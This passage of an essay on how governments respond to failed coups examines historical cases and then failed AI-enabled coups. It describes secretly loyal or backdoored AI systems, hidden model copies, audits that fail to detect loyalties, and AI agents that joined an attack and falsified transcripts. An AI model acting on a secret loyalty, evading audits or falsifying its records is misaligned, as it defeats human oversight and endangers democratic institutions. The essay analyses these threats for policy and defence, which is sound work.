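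The government's treatment of the HDP, a left-wing party with mainly Kurdish support, is the clearest sign that it was using the coup against its opponents. Parliament had lifted the immunity of many HDP deputies two months before the coup, so the government was already moving against the party, but the coup made it easier to continue. The HDP condemned the coup, as did every other party in parliament. In November 2016 police arrested its co-leaders, Selahattin Demirtaş and Figen Yüksekdağ, on terrorism charges unrelated to Gülen. The European court later found that Demirtaş's detention had the hidden purpose of stifling pluralism.

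In April 2017, during the state of emergency, 51.4 per cent of Turkish voters approved a constitution that abolished the post of prime minister and gave the president much greater powers. Stevens had made a similar change in Sierra Leone, though he needed only parliament's approval. Turkey has had no coup attempt since 2016. The purge may have helped to prevent one, but it also weakened the courts, the press and the opposition, which voters would need to remove a government peacefully.

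France's response partly resembled Turkey's, because de Gaulle also ruled by decree after a coup attempt and picked judges. But he gave up his emergency powers after five months, his purge was much narrower, and the Council of State was still able to annul one of his courts. In Turkey in 2016, a judge considering a similar ruling had reason to fear losing their post, because thousands of colleagues had just lost theirs.

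### Whether one coup leads to another

In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), John Londregan and Keith Poole studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. Poor countries have more coups, and coups might keep countries poor, so in a simple comparison the effects of poverty could look like the effects of an earlier coup. They therefore estimated both effects together. They found that a coup still made further coups more likely but had little effect on economic growth.

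The data behind the "coup trap" concern governments that soldiers overthrew. Officers learn from a successful coup that force works, and soldiers often remain in power afterward. They may learn the opposite from a failed coup, so the idea cannot simply be applied to Germany in 1920 or Spain in 1981.

The LSE students used more recent data, covering 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. Predicted coup risk was about ten percentage points higher in countries that had had a coup within the past five years. Military influence in government was the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next variable. This supports reforms like Spain's, which reduced the army's role in politics, although the model did not test such reforms.

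The same model linked stronger judicial constraints on the executive to a higher risk of a coup. The students suggest that in some countries the ruling group uses courts against its opponents. Whatever the reason, it would be rash to treat the model's other associations as causes. The model also missed the attacks on the US Capitol in 2021 and on government buildings in Brasília in 2023. Such models focus on armies and weak institutions, so they are poorly suited to detecting an elected leader who refuses to accept defeat.

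In *Seizing Power*, which draws on interviews with participants in Ghana's many coup attempts, Naunihal Singh offers an explanation of how one attempt might affect the next. He treats a coup as a coordination problem. Most officers care less about who governs than about being on the winning side and not having to shoot at other soldiers. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, often by seizing a radio station. De Gaulle and Juan Carlos used television to create the expectation that the coups would fail.

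allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* reports that there is little firm evidence that a coup in one country makes coups elsewhere more likely. It also gives Singh's view that recent African plotters draw less on events abroad than on their own countries' long histories of military intervention. If he is right, a government's response matters mainly because its own officers will remember it when they judge how many colleagues would join them. But Singh studied why attempts succeed or fail, not what sentences do.

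### Trials and amnesties after dictatorships

A larger literature examines transitional justice, or how new democracies deal with crimes committed under earlier regimes. Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink compared 100 countries that had been through a political transition. They found that human rights prosecutions were associated with less torture, killing and other repression afterwards, and that countries may benefit when their neighbours prosecute.

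Tricia Olsen, Leigh Payne and Andrew Reiter studied a database of measures taken between 1970 and 2007. They found that neither trials nor amnesties improved human rights and democracy on their own, but countries that used both did improve. In later work with Geoff Dancy, Sikkink and others, they linked prosecutions to better protection from state violence, and some amnesties to gains in civil and political rights.

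The data on combining trials and amnesties do not make a case for prosecuting leaders and sparing followers. A country could count as having used both if it pardoned one group in one decade and tried another much later. Germany after the Kapp Putsch would count too, although its amnesty spared nearly all the leaders.

These researchers mostly measured how governments treated their citizens, not whether soldiers attempted another coup. They also studied crimes by people who had held power, sometimes for decades. *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account*, a Talking Points Memo article by two political scientists who collect data on coups, explains that a dictator who expects prison may cling to power, so punishing his predecessors can delay a transition. Failed plotters do not have to be persuaded to give up office, which removes one of the main arguments for an amnesty.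 The case against an amnesty is weaker for plotters who still hold hostages, as Tejero did, or for a president who is still in office after a failed self-coup.

### How rarely courts convict leaders

Da Ros and Gehrke (2026), in *How to Bring Authoritarians to Justice*, found only eleven former heads of government since 1946 whom permanent civilian courts in their own countries had convicted for coups or self-coups. Most of these convictions followed successful coups, after the regimes they created had collapsed. Before 2026, three leaders had been convicted for failed attempts: Surat Huseynov in Azerbaijan, Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Pedro Castillo in Peru. Yoon, sentenced to life in February 2026, would be the fourth if his conviction survives his appeal.

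Some convictions also did not last. Huseynov was pardoned in 2004, five years after his conviction, and courts in Pakistan and Bolivia overturned verdicts against Pervez Musharraf and Jeanine Áñez. A clear law did not deter Bolsonaro, who had signed the 2021 act on crimes against democracy under which the court convicted him.

More often, democracies remove a leader without punishing him further. According to Talking Points Memo, impeachment and removal are the most common outcome for leaders whose self-coups fail in democracies. The only failed self-coup leader in its dataset who has kept his office is Nayib Bukele of El Salvador, who took armed soldiers into the legislature in 2020. His party won a large majority the next year, and he has since weakened the limits on his power.

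The article argues that failed leaders who escape punishment are more likely to return to politics, and that punishing them should deter others. Bukele's case supports the first claim. Hugo Chávez's case gives the argument less support. He led a failed coup against Venezuela's elected government in 1992 and spent two years in prison before a new president freed him. He won the presidency in 1998 and then dismantled many of the checks on his office. Prison did not end his career and may even have helped him by making him famous, although a longer sentence or a ban from office would have kept him out of the 1998 election.

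With so few cases, statistics could easily miss even a large effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a new coup attempt is 5 per cent a year where governments are lenient, and that severe punishment halves it. Researchers who followed ten countries of each kind for ten years would expect five attempts in the lenient group and two or three in the severe group. But there would still be nearly a one-in-four chance that the severe group had at least as many attempts as the lenient one. To reduce that chance to one in twenty, they would need almost forty countries in each group, and the two groups would have to be alike in every other respect.

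## What would change if a failed power grab had used AI

The coups in Berlin, Algiers and Seoul failed largely because people would not cooperate. Officials refused to work for Kapp, French conscripts ignored rebel officers, and some Korean soldiers stalled. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI systems to do work that once needed many human supporters. If such a coup failed, the government would face the same choices about courts, punishment and mercy, but the plotters would have relied on software for some of their most important help.

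### How AI could replace supporters

The fullest account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. It concerns AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, planning and hacking, and describes three risk factors.

One way to seize power with AI is to make an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that the army's robots obey him, and get his way during a war scare because nobody wants to delay their deployment. A second way is to give an AI system a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against the system's declared purpose. The head of an AI company could have a secret loyalty built into the systems that design its next products, and so eventually into systems that an army buys. A third way is to gain exclusive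 access to powerful systems. A few executives or officials could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to hack automated weapons, or to build new weapons without employees who might report it.

In an ordinary military coup, plotters could use AI to make victory look inevitable, much as earlier plotters used captured radio stations. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell them all that the army already supports the coup.

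Forethought's recommendations are about prevention, and hardly anyone seems to have written since then about what a government should do after a failed attempt. The closest work is technical. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open problem whether investigators can find a secret loyalty in a finished AI system and remove it without knowing what activates it. There is no comparable literature on trials, purges or amnesties, so one can only infer what the older cases imply for an AI-enabled coup.

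### Deterrence when the plotter expects to win

AI would probably raise p, the plotter's chance of success in the earlier condition pG > (1 − p)qS, because a leader who needs fewer people has fewer who can refuse. If the gain G is still 10 and the punishment S still 20, the chance of punishment q must then be much higher to deter him:

| p | pG | (1 − p)S | The attempt pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
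| 0.3 | 3 | 14 | q is below about 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | q is below 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 6 | always |

When p is above two thirds, even guaranteed punishment for failure does not deter the plotter. At p = 0.7, for example, he still expects to gain 1. Longer sentences help only up to a point. To deter him, guaranteed punishment would have to impose a loss of more than 23 at p = 0.7, and more than 90 at p = 0.9. If 20 already stands for most of a person's remaining life, no court can impose a loss of 90.

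AI may also lower q, because a plot with fewer accomplices has fewer potential witnesses. It may raise G, since Forethought thinks a successful leader could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. At p = 0.5, if G doubles to 20, punishment must be certain to remove the expected gain.

Helpers are easier to deter because they usually gain less. Suppose a security chief values success at only 2 and faces the same punishment. Even at p = 0.7, he will refuse if he thinks the chance of punishment is above about 0.23. So the threat of prosecution may still deter the few people the leader cannot replace, even when it no longer deters the leader.

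For leaders, it makes more sense to reduce p. Safeguards that cut it from 0.7 to 0.3 bring the threshold for q back to 0.21 without changing prison sentences. Forethought also expects many potential plotters to be opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. A failed coup might lower p for the next plotter by showing that the safeguards work. It might also show him which safeguard to attack first, much as the Spanish plotters of October 1982 changed the order of their targets after 23-F.

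### Systems that remain after the arrests

AI would affect punishment's ability to incapacitate plotters more than its ability to deter them. An AI model is a program trained on large amounts of data. The results of that training are stored as weights, which are lists of numbers that anyone with access can copy like any other file. Imprisoning a company's chief executive therefore does not remove a model that is loyal to him, and a copy may be running on rented computers abroad.

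The authorities would have to secure the weights, the computing power needed to run them, and the passwords and digital keys that give people and programs access. They would then have to look for copies and audit the remaining systems. If they restored normal access before finding the copies, they might have to start again. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests a remote off-switch that people control and that works even if the model does not behave as intended.

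Forethought also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights immediately after training and storing it in several safe places. If the fingerprint still matches after a coup, nobody has altered the weights since training. But a match can't rule out a loyalty that someone inserted during training, because the fingerprinted weights would already contain it.

Later models may also be affected. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes scenarios in which secretly loyal systems take over AI research and train their successors to share the loyalty. Investigators would then have to go back to a version from before the plot and discard everything built since. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, illustrate how much work this could take with an invented case in which foreign agents corrupt a widely used programming model. The company finds out nine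 months later. By then the model has written so much software that businesses and the government have to rewrite years of infrastructure, because they cannot tell safe code from unsafe.

An audit might clear some AI systems, but probably not enough. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits rarely exposed a hidden loyalty, though they did so somewhat more often when the auditors knew whom it favoured, as investigators usually would after a failed coup. Even so, a government might reasonably retire every model it could not clear, as France disbanded rebel regiments without first establishing each soldier's guilt.

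The conditions of custody would also matter more. Milans could receive fellow plotters while awaiting his final judgment, but they still had to find soldiers. A prisoner whose AI system outside still followed his orders might only need to get a short message to it.

Milans and Armada were too old to be dangerous by the time they were released early. A stored AI model would not become harmless with age in the same way, although newer systems will eventually outclass it. Before releasing a plotter early, a parole board would have to ask whether the authorities had accounted for every copy, and how dangerous a model of that generation still was.

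### Who is responsible for obeying

The lieutenants who followed Tejero could see that they were holding parliament hostage, whereas an engineer who prepares training data may see only a small and apparently harmless part of a plan. Her best defence would therefore be that she did not know. The defence of due obedience should be weaker for her than for a soldier, because a civilian employee has no military duty to obey and can resign.

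Judging employees by what they knew and did would be fairest. Someone who inserted a secret loyalty into an AI system knowing what it was for, or who switched off a safeguard to help the plotters, took part in the coup. Someone who carelessly approved an inadequate test may deserve dismissal but has not joined a conspiracy. In one of Forethought's scenarios, managers reject ethical limits on an AI that works as an engineer because the limits would reduce productivity. The AI later complies with a request to insert secret loyalties because the request is not illegal. Those managers made a bad decision, but treating them as plotters merely because of what happened later would be unjust.

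The same questions apply to officials. A minister who skips a security test during an international crisis may be reckless, frightened or part of the plot, and the paperwork could look the same in all three cases.

Developers could try to give AI systems some of the conscripts' reluctance. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues for designing systems to comply with the law and compares this with a corporate officer's overriding duty to obey the law. Such a design would help most against plainly illegal orders. But in a self-coup the order comes from a lawful president, perhaps with a legal opinion attached. Forethought admits it is unclear what an AI system should do when the authorities disagree about the law.

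### What logs can prove

A coup that depends on computers could leave better records than one that officers plan in person. Logs can record which account changed a file, when, and which version of a model was running. They are less useful for establishing who was using the account and what that person wanted.

Records of the AI's activity may be incomplete or false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs a July 2026 incident that was not a coup, in which about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The investigators traced most of the activity, but some records were missing and the agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

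Human plotters could tamper with records too, especially if they ran the AI company. Forethought therefore recommends security that holds up even against senior executives. Prosecutors would be in a stronger position if an outside body already held copies of the logs on the day of the coup.

Intention would be harder to prove. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) notes that legal concepts such as intention and causation are hard to apply to the harmful actions of autonomous AI agents. A chief executive could claim that his system misunderstood him or acted by itself, and he might be right. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that in July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some political questions. The company said this was unintended. A court that found a model favouring its owner would therefore still need evidence that somebody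 intended this, such as messages, payments or an accomplice's testimony.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an incident like the one at Hugging Face could take weeks or months. France could try Challe quickly because everyone knew who had commanded the regiments, but moving that fast after a power grab that used AI could mean trying people before anyone understood what the systems had done. The government could remove suspects from their posts and cut off their access at once, and try them later.

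### When the state needs the suspects' colleagues

To find the copies and repair the systems, the government would need people who understood them, and many of them would work for the company where the plot began. Spain had a similar problem with its army. If the government arrested all of the company's technical staff, it might be unable to investigate the company or run the hospitals and ministries that relied on its models.

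If the government arrested nobody, suspects might investigate themselves. Forethought warns that the leading AI project could be the only organisation with enough expertise to vet its own systems. Seeckt and his staff had similar power over the German army's purge after the Kapp Putsch in 1920. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, METR relied heavily on an OpenAI model to analyse the transcripts, although other copies of that model had joined the attack.

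A state can reduce this dependence more easily than it can acquire a second army. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to buy AI from several companies and to get the tools for testing each system from a different source than the system itself. Banerjee and Aarne want teams from the intelligence agencies to test companies' security, which would also give the state some experts of its own. These arrangements have to be in place before a coup attempt, since an agency can hardly train such experts in a week.

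Afterwards, it would help to clear innocent employees quickly and in writing. Unlike soldiers, they can leave for another company, and they may do so if they fear arrest.

Access to evidence should not depend on the company's goodwill either. A commenter on the forum version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI's terms of access and suggested that the law should require companies to accept investigations of incidents above a certain severity. Such a requirement is easier to justify after an attempted coup, because the people granting access may be suspects.

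### Who controls the seized systems

To secure the plotters' AI systems, the government would have to take control of them, and systems that could help a company seize power could also help a government abuse its own. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that using AI agents to enforce the law could give the people who control them unprecedented legal power, and that near-perfect enforcement could make unjust laws harder to resist. A frightened government with emergency powers and the plotters' AI systems would have the means to abuse its power, and the failed coup would give it an excuse.

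The surviving government could also use the danger to put its own supporters in charge of AI companies that had nothing to do with the plot. Turkey's purge after the 2016 coup attempt reached far beyond the people who took part. De Gaulle gave up his emergency powers, but a government that had acquired AI systems able to do the work of millions of officials during the emergency might not.

It would probably be safest to separate the power to stop the systems from the power to use them. The executive could disconnect a model immediately, but a court or a committee with opposition members would have to approve any further use, and the approval would expire after a fixed period. In the Canal ruling, the Council of State accepted limits on the rights of the defence only as far as they were indispensable, and judges could apply a similar test to the seizure of computers.

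Even this arrangement would work only if the government were not behind the coup. If a president had attempted it, as in South Korea, parliament and the courts would need their own technical staff and a way to cut off his access without his signature.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company supplies the AI system that a country's defence ministry uses to send written orders. The company's chief executive has a secret loyalty built into the system. On the night of the coup, it holds back orders to troops near the capital while automated guard vehicles surround parliament. A deputy minister waits at home, ready to announce an interim government. But a duty officer phones her commander to check a strange order, and the two alert other units. By morning, soldiers have freed parliament and nobody has died.

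The people and systems involved might fall into the following groups:

| Group | Who or what | What happened | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Chief executive, deputy minister | Planned the coup and expected to rule | Trial for the most serious offence |
| Helpers | Security chief | Switched off logging, knowing why | Trial as a participant |
| Helpers | First engineer | Built the loyalty after hearing that it was an emergency feature | Trial if she knew or deliberately avoided knowing |
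| Bystanders | Manager who saw gaps in the logs | Said nothing | Individual review, perhaps dismissal |
| Bystanders | Several hundred other employees | Did their normal work | Written clearance |
| Whistleblowers | Second engineer | Helped at first, then warned parliament two days before | Large reduction or immunity |
| AI systems | The loyal model and its successors | Held back orders, or may share the loyalty | Isolation, audit and probably retirement |

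The deputy minister resembles Armada, and the lesson of the Spanish appeal applies well here. A much shorter sentence for staying in the background would give plotters another reason to use machines for the visible part.

The first engineer is the hardest to judge. Suppose she asked for written authorisation, received none and carried on. She had more time to think than a lieutenant in a corridor, but she had seen no weapons. Her request is good evidence that she had doubts, but weaker evidence that she knew about a coup. A short sentence and a ban on similar work might be enough.

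The second engineer's case shows why the rules on cooperation matter. If the state punishes her severely, the next person in her position may keep quiet. But if anyone who reports a plot receives complete immunity, its leader could prepare a report and send it only when the plan seemed likely to fail. A court could decide how much to reward her by weighing how early she came forward, how much she risked and how much she had contributed to the plot. South Korea's court took a similar approach to General Kwak. The duty officer deserves thanks and perhaps a medal, like Colonel Cho.

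The chief executive may offer to reveal where he has hidden copies of the model in exchange for a shorter sentence. This is another form of the surrender problem, and refusing to negotiate could be dangerous. But he could reveal some copies and keep others hidden, so the reduction should depend on checks by independent experts, and he should lose it if an undeclared copy turns up later. A general amnesty would not give the state this leverage.

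Punishing the AI systems would serve no purpose, because nothing suggests that the threat of prison affects how a model acts. A model also has no right to be presumed innocent, so if one was loyal to the plotters, the ministry could replace every related system on suspicion alone. Dismissing people that way would be unjust. The court should keep a sealed copy of the loyal model for the defence to examine, even though every surviving copy carries some risk.

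An AI system that refused to help would deserve closer study, but not automatic trust. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent recognised that the plan was malicious and did not take part. A commenter on the forum version of METR's report wanted such agents honoured and remembered. But other agents running on the same models joined the attack, so one copy's refusal is weak evidence of what another copy will do.

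### Whether existing law would cover it

The vehicles around parliament make this case fairly easy, because capturing a legislature with armed machines is still a use of force. A case is harder when the plot involves only one person or fails before any vehicle moves.

American law has several gaps for a coup plotter who uses AI in place of people. The constitution limits treason to waging war against the United States or helping its enemies, and a conviction requires two witnesses to the same act or a confession in open court. In 1807 the Supreme Court held that waging war requires an actual assembly of people, and robots might not count. Seditious conspiracy, the crime for which juries convicted the leaders of the Proud Boys and Oath Keepers, requires at least two people who agree to use force, so it would not cover a chief executive whose only help came from software. The offence of rebellion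 or insurrection can apply to someone acting alone, but carries at most ten years in prison and a ban on holding federal office.

Computer-crime law would cover an outsider who hacked the ministry, but it is less certain to cover the chief executive inside his own company. The Supreme Court decided in 2021 that a person who is allowed to obtain information does not exceed his authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose. Prosecutors could instead charge the chief executive with intentionally damaging the ministry's computers, with fraud, or with making defective defence equipment in order to harm national defence. These are serious crimes, but the public would not learn from a conviction for any of them that he had tried to overthrow the government.

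German law is better suited to prosecuting a lone plotter, because its definition of high treason does not require an accomplice. It also punishes preparation separately, but both offences require force or the threat of force. Spanish law defines rebellion as a violent and public rising, which describes the use of the vehicles much better than a secret change to an order system.

Forethought points out that inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal in itself. A legislature could make it a crime to hide such a loyalty in a system intended for public authorities, and specify that armed machines count as force. The law would need careful wording so that it didn't send people to prison for research like that of Lamerton and Roger, who built secretly loyal models to find out whether auditors could detect them. The legislature would also have to pass the law before a plot took place.

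### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can argue that such a coup is unlikely. Kapp took Berlin, but strikers and officials kept him from governing. Forethought replies that AI workers could replace such people, but this would require far more automation than any government has today. If several companies have similarly capable systems, they can also check one another's products and help defend the state.

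The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*, an interview with a Forethought researcher, mentions an estimated 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. That estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation from past cases, but it is high enough to justify preparation, given what a successful coup could do.

Technical doubts are harder to assess because the systems change so quickly. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for an attacker, though they expected this might soon change. Their assessment is less reassuring given that the Hugging Face agents coordinated a large attack and tried to hide what they had done, although no one had given them a political aim. A commenter on *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* objects that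 language models lack human continuity, so "loyalty" is hard to apply to them. But a disposition stored in the weights can reappear in every copy without any memory of earlier conversations. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* states that people can already train simple secret loyalties into publicly available models.

A more practical objection is that a failed AI-enabled coup might look like an ordinary crime. Most attempts would probably fail early, when a colleague notices an unauthorised change to a model or a missing log. The company might dismiss the person responsible and tell nobody. Prosecutors who heard about it might see it as fraud, hacking or trade secret theft. Some senior Spanish officers did not take even Tejero's first plot seriously.

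If this objection is right, special courts and emergency powers would be the wrong response to most failed attempts, and an ordinary conviction might be enough to keep the offender away from powerful systems. But officials could miss the early stages of something more serious. Companies should therefore have to report hidden changes to important models even when the motive is unknown, and governments should publish as much of what they find as they safely can.

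Governments can also make the opposite mistake of calling an ordinary crime a coup to gain wider powers. If the evidence proves only unauthorised access, prosecutors should charge only that, with the restraint that South Korea's Supreme Court required in Han Duck-soo's case.
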